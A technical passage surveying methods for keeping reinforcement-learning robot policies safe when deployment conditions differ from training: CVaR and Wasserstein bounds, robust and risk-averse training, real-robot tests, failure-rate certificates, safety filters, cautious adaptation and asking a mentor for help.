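The dual form of CVaR can't provide this margin for new states, because it only reweights training episodes. A different bound can, if costs change only a little. The Wasserstein distance W between two cost distributions is the smallest average change in cost per episode that turns one into the other. If W is the distance between the training and deployment costs of the same policy, then:

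CVaR_α in deployment ≤ CVaR_α in training + W/α

To prove this, we can pair each training episode with a deployment episode so that their costs differ by W on average. For any threshold w, the amounts by which the two costs exceed w differ by no more than the costs themselves. CVaR is the minimum over w of w + E[(Z − w)⁺]/α. This expression changes by at most W/α at every w, so CVaR also changes by at most W/α.

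At α = 0.05, a distance of 0.1 can raise CVaR by at most 2, so the warehouse robot's CVaR could rise from 18 to 20. It reaches this limit if the whole change falls on the worst 5% of episodes, since adding 2 to the cost of each one raises the average cost over all episodes by 0.1 and CVaR by 2.

The bound holds even when deployment includes episodes that were impossible in training, as on the ramp where the robot falls in 2% of episodes at a cost of 10,000. The falls move the cost distribution by 200, so the bound is 18 + 200/0.05 = 4,018, and the true CVaR is 4,014. But a developer can calculate the bound only after learning how often the robot falls and what a fall costs.

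To use the bound in advance, the developer has to assume that cost changes smoothly with conditions. If each extra kilogram of load adds at most 0.05 to an episode's average cost, two extra kilograms give a distance of at most 0.1 and raise CVaR by at most 2, even if no simulated robot carried that load. The assumption fails if the extra weight makes the robot tip over at every corner.

A distance of 0.1 is also a small allowance, equivalent to one more toppled rack (cost 50) in every 500 episodes. To allow for a distance W, the developer has to train with a budget of d − W/α. This budget is 10 for W = 0.5. It is zero for W = 1, a distance equivalent to one more toppled rack in every 50 episodes. Smaller tail levels need more margin. At α = 0.001, a distance of 0.1 could raise CVaR by 100.

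### A risk measure over possible environments

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) presents RAMU, a method that starts from a probability distribution over possible environments. RAMU averages over the randomness within each environment as usual, but across environments it applies a risk measure such as CVaR, which gives more weight to those with higher predicted cost. This avoids the search for a worst environment.

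The algorithm needs data from only one training environment. For each recorded step, it does the following:

1. Take the change from the old state to the new one, and stretch or shrink each of its components by a random amount of up to 20%. Do this five times, to imitate five environments.
2. Use the cost critic to predict the future cost from each of the five altered states.
3. Sort the predictions and average them, with the largest weight on the worst.
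4. Train the critic towards this weighted average.

The experiments use a risk measure called the Wang transform, set so that the worst of the five predictions gets a weight of about 46% and the best about 6%. If the predictions are 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10, the target is about 31, whereas the plain average is 20. The algorithm treats rewards the same way, giving the largest weight to the lowest prediction.

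Queeney and Benosman's main result is that this is equivalent to a robust problem. An adversary changes the probabilities of the environments, separately for each state and action, and the policy has to keep its mean cost within the budget under the worst such change. The risk measure determines how much the adversary can change the probabilities. With CVaR, it can make any environment up to 1/α times as probable at every step. This adversary is stronger than the one in the dual form of CVaR for whole episodes, which has to spread a single factor of 1/α over the episode.

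The theorem covers only environments in the developer's distribution, since reweighting can't create new ones. The way the algorithm generates environments limits the set further. If the simulated warehouse is flat, the robot's height never changes, and increasing a change of zero by 20% still gives zero, so none of the generated environments contains a ramp.

Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU on five simulated tasks, such as walking, with episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 100 unsafe steps. After training, they varied the physics and counted how often a policy's mean cost stayed within the budget. Reward and cost are relative to standard safe training:

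| Training method | Policies within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Most of RAMU's gain came from training on altered steps. Taking a plain average over them raised the share from 51% to 74%, and using the risk measure instead added another six points.

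Domain randomisation did about as well when its simulators included some of the test conditions. When it randomised a different physical parameter from the one that changed in the tests, it was barely better than standard training. A developer who guesses wrong about what will change can therefore get almost no added protection. RAMU doesn't require this guess, but one in five of its results still exceeded the budget.

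### A penalty where simulators disagree

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, keeps domain randomisation and adds the missing margin. It rests on this bound for discounted costs:

real mean cost ≤ simulated mean cost + γL/(1 − γ) · average error in the next state

The error is the Wasserstein distance between the next state in the simulator and in reality, averaged over the simulators and the states that the policy visits in simulation. L limits how quickly expected future cost can change between nearby states. This is the same kind of smoothness assumption as before, and again the simulated and real states don't have to overlap. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, an average error of 0.01 per step can add about 1 to the total.

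The real error is unknown, so SPiDR estimates it from how much the predictions of several simulators differ. At each step, it gives the current state and action to simulators with different physical parameters and measures the variance v of their predicted next states. It then trains with the cost c + λv, where λ is a penalty weight. This penalizes actions whose outcomes depend strongly on the unknown parameters, such as sharp turns at high speed.

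Their theorem shows that if the penalty is at least as large as the error term, a policy that keeps the penalised cost within the budget also keeps the real mean cost within it. But the proof that disagreement can provide such a penalty needs further assumptions, including that the real dynamics are close to the mixture of simulators. This condition fails if the real robot can reach a next state that no simulator can produce. Even when the assumptions hold, the bound on the real error contains a term for the mismatch between the simulators and reality, which neither a larger λ nor more simulators can remove.

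If none of the simulators includes a ramp, they all predict a flat floor, so v doesn't reflect the danger of a ramp. Their disagreement shows only the uncertainty that the developer built into them.

### Tests on real robots

The evidence for SPiDR is unusually good for a robust training method, because As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and then measured cost on two physical robots. One was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The other was the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to walk at commanded speeds. The Go1's cost counted the steps in which any joint was too close to the end of its range.

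On both robots, domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on the hardware, while SPiDR met it in both. A repeat on the Go1 with a different learning algorithm gave the same result. RAMU, trained in a single simulator, completed about 12% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR completed all of its own. As and colleagues note that RAMU might do better if combined with domain randomisation.

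Simpler remedies failed on the car. In simulation, domain randomisation still violated the constraint after the throttle parameter's range was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. On the real car, training with a lower budget reduced the cost, but not by enough. Even a training budget of zero failed, because the algorithm couldn't find a policy that met it. Lowering the budget adds a uniform margin across all actions, while SPiDR's penalty applies mainly where the simulators disagree.

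SPiDR also worked in a test its theory covers poorly. In a simulated version of the car task, the training simulators left out tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics, which the test simulator included. SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the budget, probably because its penalty produced slower driving, which also helps against errors that all the training simulators share.

These results are limited evidence of safety on first use because each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. Ten trials contain on average only 0.5 episodes from the worst 5%, so the trials support a claim about mean cost but are too few to support one about CVaR.

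As and colleagues also used the real robots to choose λ. They recommend starting with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first trial is safe if the initial value is large enough, but the developer has to know roughly how wrong the simulator is to pick that value.

### Training with disturbed actions

A simpler way to imitate unknown physics is to disturb the robot's actions. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2025) train a "guide" policy in simulation with these disturbances. A "student" policy then learns the task in the new environment, and once a cost occurs, the guide takes over for the rest of the episode.

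Zubia and colleagues prove that if the guide's expected cost is within the budget for all dynamics within some distance δ of the simulator's, it is also within the budget in every environment of a bounded set. The robot must have the same actions in the simulator and the new environment, and its observations in the new environment must translate into simulator states without losing information about safety. Because δ is defined to be large enough to reach every environment in the set, the hard part is training a policy that is safe up to δ, and the theorem does not show how to do that. They say that a formula linking the amount of noise to δ exists only in special cases, so they test different amounts.

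They varied the robot's mass and friction from half to one and a half times the normal value, in 64 combinations. The table shows the highest expected cost over these combinations for guides trained without noise and with a 29% weight on random actions:

| Environment | Budget | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 805 | 3.2 |
| Five hazards in changing places | 8 | 863 | 96 |
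| Eight hazards and eight movable vases | 25 | 537 | 859 |

Noise made the guide safe in the simplest environment, helped in the second without making it safe, and came with a higher cost in the third. The differences between noise levels may be due to chance, because Zubia and colleagues report only one batch of guides. But only two guides in the report stayed within the budget in their worst conditions, both in the simplest environment. A policy trained with disturbances therefore still needs to be tested under changed physics.

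The students did better than you would expect from these figures. In the five-hazard environment, when the robot was heavier and friction was lower, a student whose guide had trained with noise had almost no excess cost from the start and earned more reward than one whose guide had trained without it.

### A limit on the probability of failure

The guarantees of RAMU, SPiDR and Zubia and colleagues all concern mean cost. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, instead bound the probability that the robot ever leaves its safe set. Their result applies to systems with two layers, such as a quadrotor, whose tilt affects its position but not the other way round. The policy trains in a simplified model in which the quadrotor takes on any commanded tilt at once. On the full system, a separate controller turns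 it towards that tilt, with some delay. The theorem is:

P(failure within T steps) ≤ δ + L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − ρ)

Here δ is the training limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, and the rest comes from imperfect tracking. The initial tilt error is e₀, and a fraction ρ of the error remains after each step. D is the total change in the commanded tilt over the episode, which adds to the error in proportion to β. L measures how strongly a tilt error changes the probabilities of the next position and velocity.

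A designer can lower the bound by using a faster controller, which reduces ρ, or a policy with steadier commands, which reduces D. But D accumulates over the episode. If L is 0.1 per degree, β is 1 and ρ is 0.5, each degree of commanded change adds 0.2 to the bound. After five degrees, the bound reaches 1 and provides no guarantee.

The theorem also assumes that the simplified model is exact apart from the tilt. If the model has the wrong mass or leaves out wind, the guarantee does not hold, however well the controller tracks its commands.

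Rabiei and colleagues simulated a quadrotor that had to reach a goal on the edge of its safe set, running 100 episodes for each controller setting. Failures occurred only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also had the largest tilt errors. The other settings had no failures, but zero failures in 100 episodes is consistent with a failure probability of up to 3%.

The test supports the idea behind the theorem but doesn't meet its conditions. The simulated motion has no random disturbances, so even a tiny tilt error always changes the next velocity, and no finite L exists. The training also limited the average cost per step, rather than the total cost, to 0.025. In a 200-step episode, that allows at least five unsafe steps, while the theorem allows an average of 0.025 per episode.

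### CVaR over what the robot doesn't know

CVaR usually describes bad luck in an environment with fixed probabilities, but it can also cover epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) uses it this way for a one-tenth-scale rally car that learns to drive off-road without a simulator. The method trains several critics, each of which predicts a distribution of future reward. The critics tend to agree about familiar states and disagree about new ones. The algorithm pools their distributions and maximises the CVaR of the result.

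Suppose five critics predict whether a fast turn will end in a crash, which has a cost of 1. Four predict no risk, and the fifth predicts a crash with probability 20%. The pooled probability is 4%, so at α = 0.1 the CVaR of cost is 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. Calculating CVaR for each critic and then averaging would give 0.2. Stachowicz and Levine prove that pooling first never gives a lower CVaR than averaging, so disagreement makes the policy more cautious. The car also starts with a low speed limit, which rises as the critics become confident that higher speeds are safe.

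The real car crashed twice during training with this method, neither time above 2 metres per second. With an earlier method that lacked these features, it crashed four times, twice above that speed. In simulation on flat ground, the car rolled over an average of 69 times during training with the full method, 122 times with a version that didn't model epistemic uncertainty, and 287 times with a standard algorithm.

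These failures happened during learning, not after a change of environment, though a learning car constantly meets states that are new to it. The method has no budget and no guarantee, and Stachowicz and Levine say they don't aim for a true safety constraint. The method can also fail if none of the critics in its ensemble predicts a danger. In one simulated rollover, only one critic predicted the risk.

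*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) derives the uncertainty from the amount of data instead. The method keeps the set of probabilities that explain the data reasonably well, called a credal set, and minimises the tail cost under the worst of them. If a cell on a map is observed ten times without a crash, the crash probability that best explains the data is zero. But a probability of 26% would still produce ten safe observations 5% of the time, so with a cut-off of 0.05 the set extends from 0 to 26%.

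This was tested on a small driving map, where a short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash about 27% of the time, while a longer route is safe. An agent that minimised CVaR under the most likely probabilities took the short route as long as its data contained no crash. The agent with the credal set never crashed, however few observations it had. This is the clearest demonstration that a CVaR objective can fail just because data is missing, and that accounting for the missing data can prevent the failure.

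This is possible on the map because the agent knows which cells it has rarely observed and has a well-observed alternative. On the ramp in the two-warehouse proof, however, the agent has no data on either braking or continuing. Both actions therefore have the same credal set, from 0 to 1, and the method provides no basis for choosing between them.

Recognising unfamiliar inputs is also harder with neural networks. Löhr and colleagues count how many training examples are close to a new input in the network's internal representation, and widen the set when there are few. If the network represents a ramp much like a flat floor, the set stays too narrow. In tests on increasingly corrupted medical images, the sets widened as accuracy fell, and tail losses were no higher than those of the competing methods and often lower. Löhr and colleagues call it an open question whether such sets can provide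 formal guarantees.

### From mean cost to CVaR

None of these six methods guarantees a limit on the CVaR of episode cost in deployment:

| Work | Guaranteed limit | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Queeney and Benosman | Mean cost | A distribution over environments that covers the real one |
| As and colleagues | Mean cost | A penalty at least as large as the effect of simulator error |
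| Zubia and colleagues | Mean cost | How far real dynamics can be from the simulator's |
| Rabiei and colleagues | Failure probability | An exact model of everything except tracking error |
| Stachowicz and Levine | None | A cautious range of actions to start from |
| Löhr and colleagues | None | Which data are relevant to a new state |

A strict enough limit on the real mean cost would also limit CVaR, but the usual budgets are far too high for this. At α = 0.05, RAMU's budget of 100 limits CVaR only to 100/0.05 = 2,000, twice the highest cost possible in a 1,000-step episode.

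A developer could instead apply one of these methods to the CVaR constraint, for example by adding SPiDR's penalty to each episode's cost before calculating the CVaR. However, SPiDR's proof depends on the mean, so it would have to be redone for CVaR.

### Is robust training too cautious?

The usual objection to robust training is that preparing for the worst sacrifices performance. In the extreme, a robot can stay safe in almost any warehouse by never moving. Zubia and colleagues had to reward their guides for covering distance, because a guide trained with only a cost limit would probably have learned to do nothing.

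The measured losses are smaller than this suggests, and several methods earned more reward than less cautious ones. RAMU's average reward under changed physics was 8% higher than that of standard safe training. On the real race car, SPiDR outperformed domain randomisation, which often drove past the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost about the same amount of reward between simulation and reality. Stachowicz and Levine's car was also faster at the end of training (3.3 metres per second against 2.9). In these tasks, crashing, falling and overshooting reduce reward as well as safety, so a policy that avoids them can improve both.

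The comparisons favour cautious policies because RAMU's figures are averages over altered environments, in which standard policies do badly. The figures don't measure what a robust policy gives up if the real environment matches the simulator. The loss would also be larger in a task where taking risks earns more reward, such as the warehouse task, whose shortcut also adds cost.

More caution eventually reduces performance. In Stachowicz and Levine's simulations, moderate risk aversion (a tail level of about 0.1) led to higher speed than no risk aversion, but speed fell sharply at tail levels of 0.05 and below. In a pole-balancing task, As and colleagues found one penalty weight that kept SPiDR within its budget for every range of motor strength they tried, but with some loss of reward.

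An ambiguity set that is too large can even reduce safety. *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Sung, Kim and Hovakimyan, 2024) tested a controller, not a trained policy, for a simulated car that turns left while another car unexpectedly turns too. At every step, the controller limits the CVaR of getting too close, under the worst distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of its prediction. With a large fixed distance, it avoided a collision in 15 of 20 runs. Some of the failures occurred because no movement satisfied the constraint or the controller couldn't find one in time.

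A second version widened the set only when the other car had recently behaved differently than predicted. It avoided a collision in all 20 runs and stayed much closer to its intended path. Sung and colleagues also gave this version a better estimate of the other car's position and speed, so the smaller set explains only part of the improvement.

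## What can be verified before release and caught during operation?

The guarantees for robust training depend on assumptions about how the real warehouse differs from the simulator. Trials in the real warehouse need fewer assumptions because they draw episodes from the deployment distribution Q. If 2% of real episodes include a ramp, about six of 300 trials will include one, even if nobody anticipated ramps. The trials can also show which of the two warehouses in the impossibility proof the robot is in, though perhaps only through an accident.

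### Counting clean trials

Suppose the developer freezes the policy, runs n independent episodes in the real warehouse and sees no failure. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

300 episodes without a failure support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate per episode. A limit of one in a million requires about 3 million episodes without a failure. At ten minutes per episode, that would take one robot 57 years of continuous operation, or a hundred robots about seven months. With one failure in 300 episodes, the limit rises to 1.6%, and with two it rises to 2.1%.

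Clean trials can also bound CVaR if the developer knows the maximum cost. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of future episodes will have a higher cost than the highest in 300 trials. If that highest cost is 10 and the maximum possible is 50, then in the worst case 1% of episodes cost 50 and the next 4% cost 10, so CVaR at α = 0.05 is at most (0.5 + 0.4)/0.05 = 18. This certifies a budget of 20, which the 2019 bound can't do with so few episodes. If the maximum possible cost is 10,000, the bound rises to 2,008. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell et al., 2022) develops this approach, using the ordered list of observed costs to bound quantiles and CVaR without assuming a shape for the distribution.

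These limits apply only while later use resembles the trials. Conditions absent from the trials, such as ice at a loading door in winter, can raise the 1% limit by as much as their share of later episodes, just as new states did in the mixture bound. A supervisor who grabs the robot during a trial also changes what the trial measures, so the developer has to count that trial as a failure unless the same supervision will be available in use.

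It also matters whether the test episodes are independent. Three hundred episodes in one warehouse provide little evidence about the next customer's building, because that evidence depends on the number of buildings tested. If the robot completes 300 clean episodes in each of ten randomly chosen warehouses, it could still fail the same test in up to 26% of warehouses, at 95% confidence.

### Certificates for new environments

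A developer with few environments may want to use the same ones for training and for the guarantee. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar make this possible in *PAC-Bayes Control* (2021). Like the PAC-Bayesian bound for CVaR, their bound applies to a probability distribution over policies. For N training environments and costs between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √((K + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N))

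K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution after training and the one chosen beforehand. If a failure has cost 1 and a success has cost 0, the average cost is the failure probability. With 1,000 simulated warehouses, no failures in training, K = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound on that probability is √(17.1/2,000), or 9.3%. A tighter version gives 1.7%.

If the developer instead trains on 700 of the warehouses and the policy has no failures in the other 300, the limit is 1%. So the certificate isn't always better than a separate test. Its advantages are that the policy can learn from every environment and that training can minimise the bound directly.

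In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2023), Hsu and colleagues trained one policy for the task and a backup policy for avoiding collisions. The backup served as a safety filter, taking over whenever the task policy's action would be unsafe. After training in simulation, they refined the policies in a more realistic set of environments and used those environments to calculate a PAC-Bayes certificate. They also tested a four-legged robot in real indoor spaces, where it performed well.

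Both certificates cover new environments drawn from the same distribution as the certified ones. They can cover a floor plan the robot has never seen, but not a different kind of building.

Importance weighting can correct for such a change if the developer knows the density ratio between later use and the trials. If they know only that the ratio is at most κ, they can multiply the limit by κ, so 300 clean trials support a limit of 4% for κ = 4. If they know the ratio for every episode, they can weight each trial by its ratio. The effective number of trials is then roughly the actual number divided by the mean square of the ratio. For the floor where slips rise from 10% to 10.5%, 10,000 trials are equivalent to about 7,700. For a rise to 15%, they are equivalent to less than one. Like the dual form, importance weighting can't cover conditions that never occurred in the trials.

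### Predicting a failure before it happens

Protection during operation starts with predicting failure. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright over a short period. A period of half a second gave the best results. The critic learns from recorded runs in which each moment is labelled by whether a fall followed within that period. A separate store of unsafe examples keeps old failures in the training data after the policy has learned to avoid them.

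The method averages the two most pessimistic predictions from five such critics, which is a CVaR over critics at a tail level of 0.4. If the critics predict probabilities of staying upright of 95%, 90%, 90%, 60% and 40%, the method uses 50%, while the plain mean is 75%.

Ju and colleagues trained the critics on flat ground and compared them with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor, while pushing the robot at random:

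| Predictor and terrain | Missed failures | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues, flat | 8.0% | 7.4% | 0.60 seconds |
| Ju and colleagues, uneven | 17.6% | 6.1% | 0.50 seconds |
| SafeFall, flat | 16.8% | 1.6% | 0.24 seconds |
| SafeFall, uneven | 24.8% | 1.3% | 0.34 seconds |

The missed-failure rate is the share of failed episodes that the monitor doesn't flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe episodes that it does. (The paper calls missed failures "false positives" because it treats "safe" as the positive result.) The new critics warn earlier and miss fewer failures, but they raise more than four times as many false alarms. They also miss twice as many failures on uneven ground as on flat ground, so the monitor gets worse under distribution shift, just as a policy can.

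These error rates may be too favourable. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of 62% on flat ground and 58% on uneven ground, but error rates below 18% would mean an accuracy above 82% if both describe the same predictions. The error rates cover only the last five steps, or a tenth of a second, of each episode.

Even if the rates are right, most alarms are false because failures are rare. Suppose one episode in 1,000 would end in failure, so that 100,000 episodes would contain 100 failures. At the rates for uneven ground, the monitor would catch about 82 of them and raise about 6,100 false alarms, or about 74 for every failure caught.

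The monitor can also miss a danger that its training data didn't include. *SEVI* (2026), which trains robots on real tasks such as inserting a USB plug, therefore uses both the predicted risk of breaking a constraint and epistemic uncertainty, which fell as the training data from a region increased. Using both signals to decide when to intervene gave a better balance of safety and performance than using either alone.

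### Filters that change the action

After a warning, something has to act on it. Ju and colleagues' filter changes the proposed action u just enough to keep predicted safety from falling too quickly:

new action = u + a · m/(‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

The vector a points in the direction that increases predicted safety fastest, and m is the shortfall in safety, or zero if there is none. σ is the critics' disagreement, and λ is a fixed penalty, set to 1,000. When the critics disagree, the denominator grows and the correction shrinks. This prevents large corrections based on unreliable predictions but weakens the filter in unfamiliar states, where the policy may be least reliable. The pessimistic average partly compensates by triggering corrections sooner.

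In simulation, robots with this filter fell less often than robots trained with domain randomisation alone, both on uneven ground and under stronger disturbances. Predicting one second ahead generally worked less well than predicting half a second ahead, because the critic was harder to train and became too conservative.

A filter can also fail by acting too late. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. It can still stop if it brakes 1.1 metres from a rack, but if it brakes a tenth of a second later, it will hit the rack. The filter in *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) checks whether the robot could still brake safely after each action. It combines 120 distance readings with 20 future moments, for 2,400 checks of the braking manoeuvre, and merges them into one constraint that it can solve with a formula.

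A four-legged robot with this filter succeeded in 73.3% of its runs on one real map and 76.7% on another. A run counted as a success only if the robot completed the route, so some of the failed runs may have ended in a safe stop rather than a collision.

The policy also has to learn to work with the filter. During training, Cinun and Hu's algorithm accounts for how the filter will change each proposed action. When they instead treated actions as unchanged, success in a strongly altered simulation fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. So adding a filter to a finished policy may work much worse than these results suggest.

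The proof of safety applies to a simplified model in continuous time, while the filter checks the braking manoeuvre only at sampled moments. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 2 metres to stop instead of 1, and a filter that still assumes full braking force will allow actions that lead to a collision. The safety claim depends on the braking model being accurate in new conditions, which is usually easier to test than a whole policy.

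A filter can also account for cost the robot has already incurred. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the policy frozen and makes actions less likely, or blocks them, if their predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget. If the robot at the junction has already used its budget of 20 by scraping two racks, the filter would reject the shortcut that costs 15. Like the other learned filters, it depends on cost predictions that may be wrong in new conditions.

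### Cautious adaptation

A robot can also start cautiously and use its first experiences to learn about its environment. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example, CARL. CARL trains several models in many simulated environments to predict the effects of actions. In a new environment, it plans with these models, penalises plans that they predict could end in catastrophe, and updates the models after each step.

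Zhang and colleagues trained CARL on simulated cars up to 0.1 units wide and tested it on cars up to 0.2 units wide. Over ten episodes with the widest car, CARL collided much less often than the other methods and was the only one to complete the turn. Caution helped much less in a pole-balancing task with training pole lengths of 0.4 to 0.8. At lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly every method failed in every episode, and CARL only delayed failure.

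They also tested a version that maximises the average of the worst half of predicted rewards, which is a CVaR objective at α = 0.5. This version relies on low predicted reward to identify catastrophes, and it did worse than the version that predicts them directly and penalises them separately. With a running robot that had a disabled joint, it earned a reward of about 750, compared with 1,400 for the other version. It also dropped the balls more often in a task with two balls in a robotic hand.

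Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, adjust the policy's caution as the robot learns. A network estimates the environment's properties from recent experience. At first, the policy chooses actions by the average of only the highest predicted costs, which is again a CVaR. As the estimate improves, the average includes more of the lower costs and the policy becomes less cautious.

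Han and Feng trained the policy in 2,048 simulated environments and tested it in 64 new ones. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, its mean cost was 8.9, compared with 11.2 for SPiDR and 35.9 for domain randomisation. Its reward was 50, compared with 83 for domain randomisation. In a driving task with a limit of 20, its mean cost was 16.8. Without the cautious start, the cost in the navigation task started above the limit and fell as the robot gathered experience. All of these tests were in simulation.

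The proof assumes that the real environment lies within the range of the training simulators, and it bounds only the mean cost. It also shows only that a safe level of caution exists after the robot has collected some minimum number of observations, so it doesn't cover the first steps, when the robot has the fewest observations.

Adaptation avoids the two-warehouse problem only if the robot can identify the warehouse before it reaches the ramp. Han and Feng prove a similar impossibility result for reward, and that result no longer applies once the policy has access to the environment's identity. But if the two warehouses differ only on the ramp, the robot cannot identify its warehouse by driving on the flat floor.

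Conditions can also change after the robot has adapted. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a sudden change can cause a burst of unsafe behaviour before the policy catches up. It argues that safety then depends on whether the system can adapt as fast as the environment is likely to change. Han and Feng's method, for example, doesn't yet handle a road that suddenly turns icy.

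Adaptation also complicates testing, because the 3/n rule applies to a fixed policy. The developer can instead fix the method of adaptation and count each whole deployment, from the first step, as one trial. Three hundred clean episodes from one robot that keeps learning are then part of a single trial.

### Asking for help

A person who knows what to do on the ramp can supply the information missing from the training data. The answer is "brake" in one warehouse and "keep going" in the other, so the impossibility proof no longer applies. Plaut and colleagues (2024), who showed the danger of asking too rarely, also gave conditions under which an agent can avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often.

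The 2025 algorithm by Plaut and colleagues works as follows at each step:

1. A default policy, learned from earlier answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar state in which it asked for help because the state was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then to keep improving the default policy.

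Because of the threshold and the smoothness assumption, each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the expected number of mistakes. The algorithm uses a smaller ε for longer periods of operation, and as the period grows, both the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero. The 2025 paper extends this result to reward, showing that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's even though the agent has only one attempt and can't undo its errors.

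Besides smoothness, the proof assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent must also observe the full state and measure distances between states perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can be just as unsafe.

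The share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls very slowly when the state has many dimensions. With n dimensions, it shrinks over T steps roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, an agent that runs for a million steps asks on 10% of them if n = 2, 53% if n = 10 and 87% if n = 50. With n = 10, it would have to run for 10²² steps to bring the share down to 10%. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that existing data could reduce the number of questions.

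The robot has to learn when asking an expert for help is worthwhile. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark in which agents train without an expert and then decide in changed environments when to hand over control. The experts' workload can be considerable. If a hundred robots each complete six episodes an hour and ask for help after every alarm, a false alarm rate of 6% produces about 36 unnecessary requests an hour.

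### When no safe stop exists

A robot can stop or ask for help only if it has a safe state to wait in. A wheeled robot on a flat floor usually does. A quadrotor that stops its motors falls, a legged robot may be unable to stop mid-stride, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger. These machines need a fallback manoeuvre, such as landing or pulling over, and the developer must show that the manoeuvre is also safe in the new conditions.

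A warning can also come too late for a fallback that would otherwise work. If the warehouse robot is moving at 2 metres per second, a warning 0.6 seconds before a collision leaves it 1.2 metres to stop. That is enough on a dry floor, where it needs 1 metre, but on the wet floor it needs 2 metres and would hit the rack at about 1.3 metres per second. The average warning time also doesn't show how short some warnings are, and some come when no correction is possible, such as when the agent in CoinRun is in mid-air.

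People need even more time. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor answers before the agent acts, but a remote operator may need several seconds to understand the scene. The robot therefore has to request help at the foot of the ramp, while it can still wait, so it must be able to recognise the ramp from there. Driving more slowly gives both the monitor and the operator more time but reduces performance somewhat.

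In some applications, nobody can answer in time and no fallback is safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.
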